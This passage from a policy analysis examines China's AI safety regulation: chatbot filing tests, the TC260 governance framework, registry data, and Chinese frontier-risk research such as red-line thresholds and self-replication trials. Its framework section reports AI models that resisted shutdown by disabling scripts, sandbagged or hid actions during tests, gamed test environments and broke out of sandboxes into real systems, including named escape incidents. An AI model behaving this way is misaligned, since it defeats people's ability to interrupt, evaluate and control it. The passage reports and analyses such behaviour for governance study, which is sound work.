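| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, sex, age, occupation | 0 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of intellectual property, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 0 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, reputation, privacy or personal data | 0 |
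| Failure in sensitive services | 2 | Inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 0 |

None of the 31 categories explicitly mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, but a few could cover dangerous output indirectly. If a chatbot explained how to make a nerve agent, an official could fail it under the category for harm to people's health or the one for any other content that the law forbids. The terrorism category would fit less well because it concerns content that promotes terrorism, which instructions for making a nerve agent need not do.

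An appendix on assessment methods gives minimum sizes for each set of test material, along with the samples and pass marks.

| Material | Minimum size and coverage | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, including 200 for each of the 8 categories in the first group and 100 for each of the 9 on discrimination | – | – |
| Questions that test output | 2,000, including 50 for each of those 17 categories and 20 for each of the other 14 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks, in both checks |
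| Questions the model should refuse | 500, including 20 for each of the 17 categories | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500, including 20 for each listed topic | 300 | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data | Every type of data, such as text or images | 4,000 items of each type checked by people and 10% by software | At least 96% acceptable to people and 98% to software |

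Companies should update the keywords every week and the questions every month. They must also sample the training data from each source before and after collecting it. They cannot use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a term that covers 29 of the 31 categories.

The questions that a model should answer are meant to stop companies from passing by making their chatbots refuse everything awkward. These questions cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes, as well as topics such as sex, age and health. A chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about Chinese politics.

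The pass marks suit this purpose, but they would work badly for catastrophic risks. Suppose TC260 added biological weapons as a 32nd category with the usual minimum of 20 questions. In a bank of 2,000, those would make up 1%. A model that gave dangerous answers to all of them would lose about one percentage point and could still pass. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, but a test for instructions that could help start an epidemic would need a separate pass mark, and probably testers who spent days trying to get round the model's refusals.

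Some other requirements are closer to what a frontier laboratory needs. Companies must audit their code regularly, check models for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers) and separate the computers used for training from those that serve customers. After an important update they must repeat the safety assessment, but they organise it themselves. CSET's translators question how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese companies compete so hard and release models so quickly.

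The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024), included a sentence on frontier risk that the 2025 standard leaves out. That sentence told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, urged caution about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and drew attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons.

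The omission is probably less serious than it looks. TC260-003 already had the same 31 categories, and its warning came with no test questions or pass mark, so a company could comply by doing very little. Still, the two documents show that the committee was aware of catastrophic risks in early 2024 and chose not to include them in the tests for public chatbots.

### How many services are on the lists

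The CAC publishes running totals for model filings and application registrations.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

The figures for the end of 2025 come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), which also reports that 446 services and 330 applications were added that year. The 2024 totals are the 2025 totals minus those additions. The February totals come from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The last row adds the 72 services and 49 applications that Digital Policy Alert reported in May for March and April. More have followed, including seven AI services that run on mobile phones, which the CAC announced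 in July.

The table is not a count of Chinese frontier models. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* examined 3,739 records from the algorithm and model filings up to April 2025. Of these, 971 were self-described "large models", but Trivium suspects that most were lightly adapted copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. DeepSeek had three records, while Alibaba and its affiliates had 66, including a customer service bot and a tool that writes minutes of video calls.

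Local subsidies further increase the number of filings. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its top reward for a filing from RMB 2 million to RMB 5 million (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of other cities also pay for filings. Companies may therefore file models they would not otherwise have launched. This makes the totals a poor measure of progress, but the subsidies should help regulators by giving companies a reason to register their models.

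Many products nevertheless seem to stay off the lists. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first phase of a clean-up campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke its rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. That is about ten times the number of services and applications on the two lists in April. Some may have been filed products with bad content, but many had probably never gone through either procedure.

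### What more than 6,000 records leave out

The largest study of the registry, *China's AI Landscape* by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, analysed more than 6,000 generative AI records up to November 2025. Private companies dominated, and five provinces accounted for over 80% of the models. Most leading developers filed products for particular markets, such as shopping, office work or entertainment. Qian concludes that the common picture of a centrally directed race with the United States is misleading.

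The records support the part about central direction fairly well. They say much less about whether anyone is racing, because the registry leaves out most of the places where a race would show up:

- New versions are mostly invisible. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appear under a single "DeepSeek" entry, although R1 was the model that startled the rest of the world in January 2025.
- Systems that a company uses only internally do not appear.
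- Research that is not open to the public is missing, including military work.
- Chinese companies' overseas services fall outside the system.
- Entries typically appear about three months after the model was ready, because they have to wait for official review.

The first of these gaps matters most for tracking capability. A company could file a modest chatbot in 2024 and then replace its model several times, each time with a far more powerful one, without the public list changing. The regulator may know more than the list shows, since the rules require companies to file changes and Bit Wise found signs that officials stay in touch with providers after launch. But Qian found that only a few developers had refiled after updates, all of them in 2022 and 2023.

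Models that never reach the public are another large gap. Bit Wise cites an estimate by the technology news outlet 36Kr that China had 305 large models in May 2024, of which only about 45% had completed a filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and the research exemption covers any they never meant to release.

The three-month delay is reasonable for a consumer product, but it starts only after a model is finished, which is too late to stop a training run.

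### Who can see what

The regulator sees much more information than the public does. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) compared the first public entries with the instruction manual for companies. The public entries were usually a single page of short answers. Weibo, a social media platform, described its list of trending searches as a sum of three kinds of popularity multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient", which readers could more or less have guessed. The manual required companies to name every dataset used for training and its source, and to upload a security self-assessment.

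| Information | Public | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Name, company, province, filing number and date | Yes | Yes |
| Short description of a filed algorithm | Yes | Yes |
| Sources of training data | No | Yes |
| Self-assessment, test questions and blocked keywords | No | Yes |
| Test accounts, with and without filters | No | Yes |
| Applications that did not succeed | No | Yes |
| Source code | No | Apparently not |

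Sheehan and Du found no sign that the registry gave the Chinese government direct access to companies' code, as some early commentators had thought. They also doubted that the CAC had the expertise to understand what it received, citing a report that ByteDance staff had to explain their algorithms to officials in metaphors and simplified language. That was before model filing existed. The CAC has since had several years of practice and help from outside testers, so the doubt is probably less justified now.

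Failures are kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC has ever held back a model because it could help someone build a weapon. The public list would show only that the model was approved late or not at all.

The public records do not include training compute, and the Guangzhou guide does not list it among the filing materials. However, companies get the form itself from their provincial office, and it may contain more detailed questions.

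At least one Chinese institution does collect part of this information. Peking University's registration form for AI models, from May 2026, covers campus projects still in development as well as finished services. Project leaders enter the number and manufacturer of their training chips, any outside cloud provider and whether it is state-owned, private or foreign, and the servers' location down to the province. They also enter the amount of training data, measured for text in tokens (words or fragments of words).

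Even these details are not quite enough to work out training compute. A common rule of thumb multiplies a model's parameter count by its number of training tokens, and then by six, but the form records the tokens and not the parameters. With 15 trillion tokens, a model of 70 billion parameters would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a model of 7 billion parameters a tenth of that. The other method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, but the form has no field for the type of chip or the length of the run.

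The CAC could learn the training compute of every newly filed public model by adding two or three fields to the model filing, for the number of chips used and how long they ran. It already makes companies list their datasets, which is more tedious than reporting those figures. But it would learn the compute only after training was over, and only if the companies told the truth.

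## How do Chinese safety standards treat catastrophic risk?

TC260 left catastrophic risk out of the tests for public chatbots, but it discusses the subject at length in its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee has published a new version every September since 2024, each covering loss of control in more detail than the one before. The framework is voluntary, so its value as evidence depends partly on how often Chinese regulators make voluntary texts mandatory, and on which passages they choose.

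### How a voluntary text gains force

A national standard usually begins when a ministry, a company or a technical committee proposes one. TC260 invites companies, laboratories and universities to help write it, publishes a draft for comment and has experts review the result. SAMR, the market regulator, issues the final text. Industry associations write standards too. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that some of these later become national standards, in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report by 央广网, the national radio broadcaster's website.

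| Type of text | Publisher | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | TC260 | None of its own | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Practice guide | TC260 | Advice | Emergency response guidelines, September 2025 |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | SAMR | Voluntary until a regulator relies on it | The security standard behind model filing |
| Compulsory national standard (GB) | SAMR | Binding | The technical standard for AI labels |

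The security standard used for model filing is only recommended, but it is compulsory in practice because the CAC can withhold a filing number from a chatbot that doesn't meet it.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both are guidance, but Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. What followed the first framework supports their prediction. TC260 released that framework in September 2024 and published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it four months later. By September 2025, labels on AI-generated content were compulsory.

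AI Safety in China (2025) reported that frontier risks had also entered China's technical standards plans by early 2025. No test for these risks is yet required before a chatbot launches. This is partly because experts everywhere still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to escape control, whereas anyone can check whether a video has a label. Labels also serve the CAC's older interest in policing online content, which probably helped them get priority.

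Regulators can use the framework informally in the meantime. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that officials could use the latest version like a ruler to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Geopolitechs's *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (September 2025) described the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI without rushing out new binding law.

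### Three versions compared

| Subject | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control | Adds reports of existing models that resisted shutdown or misled testers, and a warning about self-improvement |
| Open-weight models | No substantial discussion of their risks | Defects spread to derived models; criminals can train malicious ones | Users can strip out safeguards, and no developer can repair every copy |
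| Risk grading | The idea of grading AI systems | Five levels, based on three factors | The same three factors, with an appendix on grading |
| Agents | No category of their own | No category of their own | Their own category of risk and a separate appendix |

According to The Straits Times, TC260 already wrote in the first version, in 2024, that it could not rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources, replicating itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such an AI might first make an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website then said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and referred to AI "breaking loose".

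Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explainer that the treatment of extreme risks was among the most important updates in version 2.0. He thought it brought existential risks into policy considerations, Sheehan and Singer report.

Coverage of biological and chemical weapons also grew between the first two versions. In 2024 TC260 mentioned that AI could help malicious actors obtain knowledge about such weapons. A year later it described how terrorists might get that knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while composing an answer. As a remedy, it proposed keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data.

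Filtering training data is one of the few remedies in the framework that applies before a model exists, as a pause would. But it would only partly address the danger TC260 describes, because a model that can search for a document depends less on having memorised it.

AI Safety in China reported on 10 September 2026 that the CAC itself had flagged loss of control and risks from combining AI with biology. Version 3.0 of the framework came out four days later.

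Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese text to discuss the risks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. Its countermeasure was only to recommend stronger assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying. Version 3.0 is more precise, noting that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer cannot update every copy. In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models because their makers design the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit. Both criticisms are correct, though making both is convenient for China, since most of the leading closed models are American and most of the leading open ones are Chinese.

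Wen says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that version 3.0 also calls for stronger management of the open-source ecosystem. AI Safety in China describes a paper by two law scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, that makes a more concrete proposal. They find that China lacks adequate ways to assess open models or track their spread, and they want a permanent centre to do both. It would sort models into three tiers by capability and distribution, with the top tier for models that would pose serious threats if used maliciously. The scholars don't think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly.

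### Grades that depend on use

Risk grading is the part of the framework that could most easily be used to limit development, because a regulator could forbid any system that receives the highest grade. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The level depends on how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates.

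Two of those factors, use and scale, concern deployment. Suppose two companies have copies of the same very capable model. One uses it to advise patients in a thousand hospitals, and the other keeps it in a laboratory to help design its successor. The hospital system would score higher on both use and scale, although the laboratory might be much closer to losing control of something dangerous. The two would score the same only on intelligence. A pause would require a threshold based on intelligence alone, stated in terms of capability or training compute.

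Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a national standard on grading. The standard's title refers to AI applications, which suggests that it would again leave out unreleased models. Grading was still on the committee's list of priorities in April 2026, so it is taking longer to become a standard than labels did.

### The warnings in version 3.0

TC260 released the third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked on it under the CAC's guidance with research institutes, companies and the CAC's technical support centre.

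In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 says that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development, as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a better AI that then does the same job faster, is a central reason why some people want a pause, since it could outpace any safety work done alongside it.

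The treatment of misbehaving models has changed tense in a similar way. In 2024 the committee speculated about future systems. In 2026 it puts deviant behaviour among the ordinary defects of models, a few lines below their habit of making things up. A model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation in order to finish a task, and may deceive evaluators or refuse a user's instructions. A boxed passage gives three examples from industry reports:

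- Some models that received a shutdown command kept working by altering or disabling the script that was supposed to stop them.
- Some recognised that they were in a test, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of isolation and entered real systems outside.

The last example resembles an incident from July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chinese models have this problem too. The Straits Times also reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a testing sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

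TC260 infers that such behaviour threatens people's ability to interrupt a model and casts doubt on safety evaluations. If a model can behave differently when tested, a Chinese official who tries out a chatbot before launch may see only its best behaviour. An international cap on capability would have the same weakness, because a model that hid its abilities could be wrongly judged to fall below it.

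A second boxed passage deals with autonomous cyberattacks. In research and testing, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks and have broken the limits of their test environments. TC260 worries that an agent with a legitimate goal could start an attack because it helps the agent reach that goal. In severe cases, this could cause a large cyber incident without warning.

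Agents also have an appendix on managing their risks, which is nine pages long in Chinese, compared with three for the appendix on grading. Earlier in 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on agents. According to AI Safety in China, it identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools. But its countermeasures include limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which evidently reflect some concern about loss of control.

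### Innovation first, and a complaint about chips

In the framework's general principles, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation the "first task", a phrase that echoes the Communist Party's stock description of economic development. The same sentence makes preventing safety risks the starting point and the ultimate aim. Chinese officials would say that the two goals support each other, and they often do, but a pause would bring them into conflict.

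TC260 commits itself most strongly to control in its fifth principle, on trusted application and preventing loss of control. There it singles out agents whose behaviour escapes control and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always" remains under human control. It is more permissive in the first principle, where it promises tolerance for research and room for error, partly through regulatory sandboxes in which companies can try new products under supervision. But it also promises timely measures against risks to national security and to human survival and development.

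In the clause most relevant to a pause, TC260 recommends that China study common criteria for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. Two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous level of capability until they agree what that level is, so common criteria would be a necessary first step. But China could study such criteria for years without adopting any. The framework also recommends working through the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the Shanghai-based international body founded in July 2026.

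TC260 lists foreign export controls among the risks to computing infrastructure, alongside stolen model weights and hijacked training runs. It complains that certain countries use technological monopolies and unilateral restrictions to cut off the global AI supply chain, which puts supplies of chips, software and services at risk. It clearly means the United States, though it doesn't name it. The complaint makes sense as a matter of *anquan*, since losing access to chips is a security problem for China even if it doesn't make models more dangerous. If American negotiators proposed talks on AI *anquan*, China would probably put chip controls on the agenda, possibly near the top.

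### What developers should do

China's binding rules mostly exempt research, but version 3.0 of the framework has guidelines for developing models as well as for deploying, operating and using them. 央广网 reports that under the framework, companies should build safety into every stage from design to retirement. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft the framework, describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks.

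Some of the more specific measures date from version 2.0:

- Developers should keep data on weapons of mass destruction out of training.
- They should be able to return to an earlier version of a model.
- People should keep the final decision at critical stages of a system's operation.
- Circuit breakers and "one-click control" should be available for extreme situations.

None of these four measures would stop a training run if the model became too capable, so a company could follow them all while training the largest model in the world. The first changes what the model learns, and the others help people correct or interrupt it.

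The promise of timely measures against threats to human survival could in principle cover an order to halt, but TC260 does not specify what would trigger one. A usable rule would, for example, require a developer to suspend training if a model copied itself to another server in more than a stated share of trials, and to resume only after fixing the problem. TC260 has now described most of the behaviour that such a rule would need to mention. It has not set the threshold or the test, and only a regulator can oblige developers to stop.

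### Who writes the next standards

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced a dedicated AI safety working group, WG9. For years it had left most of the subject to a group that also handled quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. The four vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute, a state centre for security evaluation and CAICT.

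Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting, on 31 March. He also suggested that countries might recognise each other's evaluation results. Mutual recognition would be useful in a pause, since each side would otherwise have to repeat every test or take the other's word.

The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more modest:

1. Classification and grading of AI applications
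2. Assessment of how mature an organisation's AI security is
3. Human-like companion services
4. Safety of agents
5. Safety guardrails, which block harmful input and output
6. Data security and personal information

The list doesn't mention catastrophic misuse or loss of control by name. The work on agents and guardrails could cover parts of both, and the list only shows what the group meant to draft first. Still, the chair wanted frontier risk at the top of the agenda and didn't get it there in the first year.

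When version 3.0 came out, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's technical support centre, named three gaps in testing: contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. These are cybersecurity concerns that overlap with frontier risk, because a failed guardrail may let through instructions for a weapon, but they don't include tests for deception or self-replication.

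Chinese agencies can move quickly once a danger has appeared. OpenClaw, an AI agent, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. The industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about it on 5 February, and the emergency team issued another in mid-March. The Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw users. By the spring, TC260 had drafted a practice guide covering installation through removal. Self-replicating AI had been in the framework for a year and a half by then, but there was no comparable guide for it.

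TC260's September 2025 emergency response guidelines show a similar preference. They set out how to classify, grade and respond to AI security incidents but, as AI Safety in China noted, do not explicitly address frontier risk. They would still be useful if an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory, because officials would have a common scale for reporting the incident and a foreign government could learn to interpret that scale.

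### Tests that nobody has published

The most explicit official tests of frontier risk come from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In February 2026 it released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, an overhaul of a set of tests from 2024. The old version covered harmful content, resistance to deliberate attacks and safety in applications. The new one adds agents, sectors such as energy and finance, and a category called frontier safety, which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields.

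A benchmark that measured all this in Chinese models would be very valuable, particularly to a government deciding when to stop, but CAICT's record gives some reason for caution. The results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, less than the 2024 plan had promised. The first results of 2026 dealt with agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the benchmark, and AI Safety in China could not tell when CAICT would test the rest.

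CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to take part. It also means that a poor score doesn't embarrass the company that built the model, and that foreign observers can't learn which Chinese model came closest to a dangerous threshold.

### Borrowed words?

A sceptic could dismiss most of this as borrowed vocabulary. Western writing on AI safety used terms such as self-replication, power-seeking and recursive self-improvement long before TC260 did. The committee could easily have copied them from foreign papers, and the official English translations suggest that it wanted foreigners to read the result. China would have good reason to publish the same document even if it intended to race.

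The growing detail in TC260's account of loss of control addresses part of the concern that its language is borrowed. Borrowed phrases tend to stay the same, but TC260 has revised its account each year to reflect new evidence. It once described loss of control as a distant possibility, and now it lists observed failures and explains what they mean for testing. Someone on the committee is following the research closely and thinks Chinese developers should know about it.

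Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 of the framework was mainly for Chinese readers. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event and saved a different initiative for the United Nations a week later. The first version had also led to domestic standards, which would have been unnecessary if it were written for show. Version 3.0 appeared shortly before a meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, but the framework comes out every September, so the timing is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose.

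None of this requires much sacrifice, and the sceptic has a stronger case about priorities. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and find no sign that control of political content will stop being the top priority. They judge that China gives more weight to development than to risk in both words and practice. The filing standard left out frontier risk, the working group doesn't list it among its priorities, and CAICT has been slow to test for it. Together, these gaps suggest that the experts who write the warnings have less influence over what companies must do, though each gap has an innocent explanation.

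The framework is therefore good evidence that technical bodies close to the regulator recognise frontier risk, but it offers little evidence that China would give anything up to reduce it. One speaker in ChinaTalk's May 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said that Beijing had accepted AI safety as a topic it needed to think through but had not made up its mind.

China's view of catastrophic risk may depend on how soon the danger seems likely to arrive. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it was unlikely in the near term. Less than a year later, TC260 described models that had broken out of their test environments and entered real systems. Those incidents fell far short of a catastrophe, but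 they make it harder to defend giving the problem a low ranking because it seems remote.

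## Who studies frontier AI risk in China, and what have they found?

TC260 has not set a point at which a developer should stop training a model, but Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, has proposed one. The laboratory belongs to a research community that has grown fast. Concordia AI, which publishes the AI Safety in China newsletter, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. These figures are from the 2026 edition of its report *State of AI Safety in China*, which EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) summarises. In the 2024 edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous half-year.

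Monthly output has therefore almost quadrupled in two years. But a single month is a noisy sample, and Chinese scientists now publish more about AI in general, so safety's share may have grown much less. The number of research groups that Concordia considers important also rose, from 11 to 28. That is probably a better sign that the field will last, because a field of 11 groups could shrink quickly if a few professors lost interest.

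Chinese safety researchers' topics have changed along with the technology. In 2024, they worked on making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, on misuse in biology and chemistry, and on whether models seek power. According to AI Safety in China, by late 2025 they were also publishing on safer models for protein research. Papers from spring 2026 cover agent security and mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts compute.

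### Who the researchers are and who pays them

| Group | Tie to the state | Main work on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed | Thresholds for stopping development; tests of Chinese and foreign models |
| CnAISDA | Government support, on unclear terms | Represents China among AI safety institutes |
| Concordia AI | Outside the state research system | Monitoring of models; commissioned tests; forums |
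| Zeng Yi's group | Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body | AI ethics and safety; also runs a Beijing safety institute |
| Tsinghua University | Public university with close government links | Policy advice and diplomacy as well as technical research |
| Fudan University | Public university | Experiments on self-replication |

Universities house 20 of the 28 groups. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the largest single presence, with a share in roughly one paper in ten.

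In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) place Tsinghua University at the centre of policy work on AI safety. Chinese academics often bring ideas to the leadership, and Tsinghua's are unusually well placed to do so. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, runs the university's centre for international security. Xi Jinping has praised Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), in a public letter.

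Yao is also among the most alarmed. At a major AI conference in Shanghai in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A scientist can evidently say this at an official event in China without losing his standing. That is weak evidence that the leadership agrees with him, but fairly good evidence that it permits discussion of the subject.

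Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation and sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models for the city government.

Unlike the other groups, Concordia earns money from consulting and commissioned tests, and much of its value lies in its contacts abroad. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, reports that a Concordia delegation briefed technical staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries, lists Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng among its contributors.

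Few others could copy that model. Nick Corvino argued in a ChinaTalk essay in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Chinese donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, just under a tenth of all donations, but EconoTimes notes that nobody has published how much of it reached AI safety. Foreign charities can't easily fill the gap, because they must either register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which has to receive the money in its own bank account.

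Most people who study frontier risk in China work for institutions that the state funds or supervises. It is safer for them to criticise a model than a policy. If the leadership decided that talk of catastrophe was holding back the economy, it could cut off most of the field's funding without banning the research.

### A safety institute made of other institutes

CnAISDA officially represents this community. It brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whereas Britain and the United States created new government bodies to work on AI safety.

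Singer and colleagues trace the idea to the first British and American institutes in late 2023. During 2024, several Chinese groups bid to become the national counterpart, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. Forming a network meant the government didn't have to choose among them, but it also left nobody in charge of testing. CnAISDA began without the £50 million annual budget or the more than 100 full-time staff that Britain's institute had at its start.

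The association's name and membership suggest that it had to make room for development as well as safety. Its name puts safety before development in English but after it in Chinese. One surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which had played little part in international AI policy. The center is a body under the industry ministry that supports more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide administrative services or to speak for development.

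CnAISDA gives foreigners someone to talk to. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary on AI safety at the World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about AI's misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Americans have had more trouble using the channel. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Conversation is still allowed, but a cautious lawyer might well advise against joint tests.

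### Red lines in Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Its guiding principle is the "AI-45° Law", which researchers at the laboratory had set out the year before. Under this principle, safety should keep up with capability over the long run, though progress may be uneven for a while. The name refers to the 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability, which represents equal progress in both.

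Calling the principle a "law" overstates it, because nobody has a unit of safety with which to measure the angle. Still, taking it seriously would mean that if safety research stalls, capability research should slow down until safety research recovers.

The framework turns this into thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning and a red line marks an intolerable risk. Together they create three zones:

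- In the green zone, a developer can release the model normally and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

To assess a model's risk, evaluators consider where it would run, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible. The same model could therefore be safer in a sealed laboratory than on the open internet. This approach makes sense for managing risk, but it would complicate a pause because two governments would have to agree about the setting as well as the model.

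The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas and published the results alongside the framework. No model crossed a red line in any area, including collusion between AI systems. The results for the other six areas are below.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
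| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green; some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |

The laboratory's tests in the last row could show that models had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, but not whether that knowledge would help anyone build a weapon. Finding that out takes detailed work on how an attacker would proceed, which the laboratory admitted it had not done.

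AI Frontiers called the exercise a significant step because Chinese evaluators had done little work on deception or the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, noted that the methods closely resembled those used in Britain and the United States. The laboratory ran some of its tests on Inspect, a program from Britain's AI Security Institute. If a pause depended on comparing test results, using the same software would remove one source of disagreement.

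The successor, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, came out in February 2026. It covers five areas and uses harder tests, including more complex cyberattacks and a self-replication test with scarce computing resources. The laboratory also studied agents that go wrong as they build up their own memories and tools, and observed the agent OpenClaw on a social network for AI agents. In a larger change, the researchers now propose and test remedies as well as measuring the danger.

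A state-backed laboratory wrote the red zone, which is the closest any Chinese institution has come to specifying a trigger for a pause. But the laboratory has no power over Alibaba or DeepSeek. No one has had to give anything up because of a red line yet, since no model in the 2025 tests reached one. The response when a popular Chinese model does reach one will be more revealing.

### Can a model copy itself?

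The most famous Chinese result on loss of control came from Fudan University, where Xudong Pan and colleagues reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". They connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer, told it to replicate itself, and counted a trial as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters succeeded in nine out of ten trials, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion succeeded in five.

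Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, so the measured rates are rough. Even a rate at the bottom of that range would matter, because a model that fails four times in five can try again.

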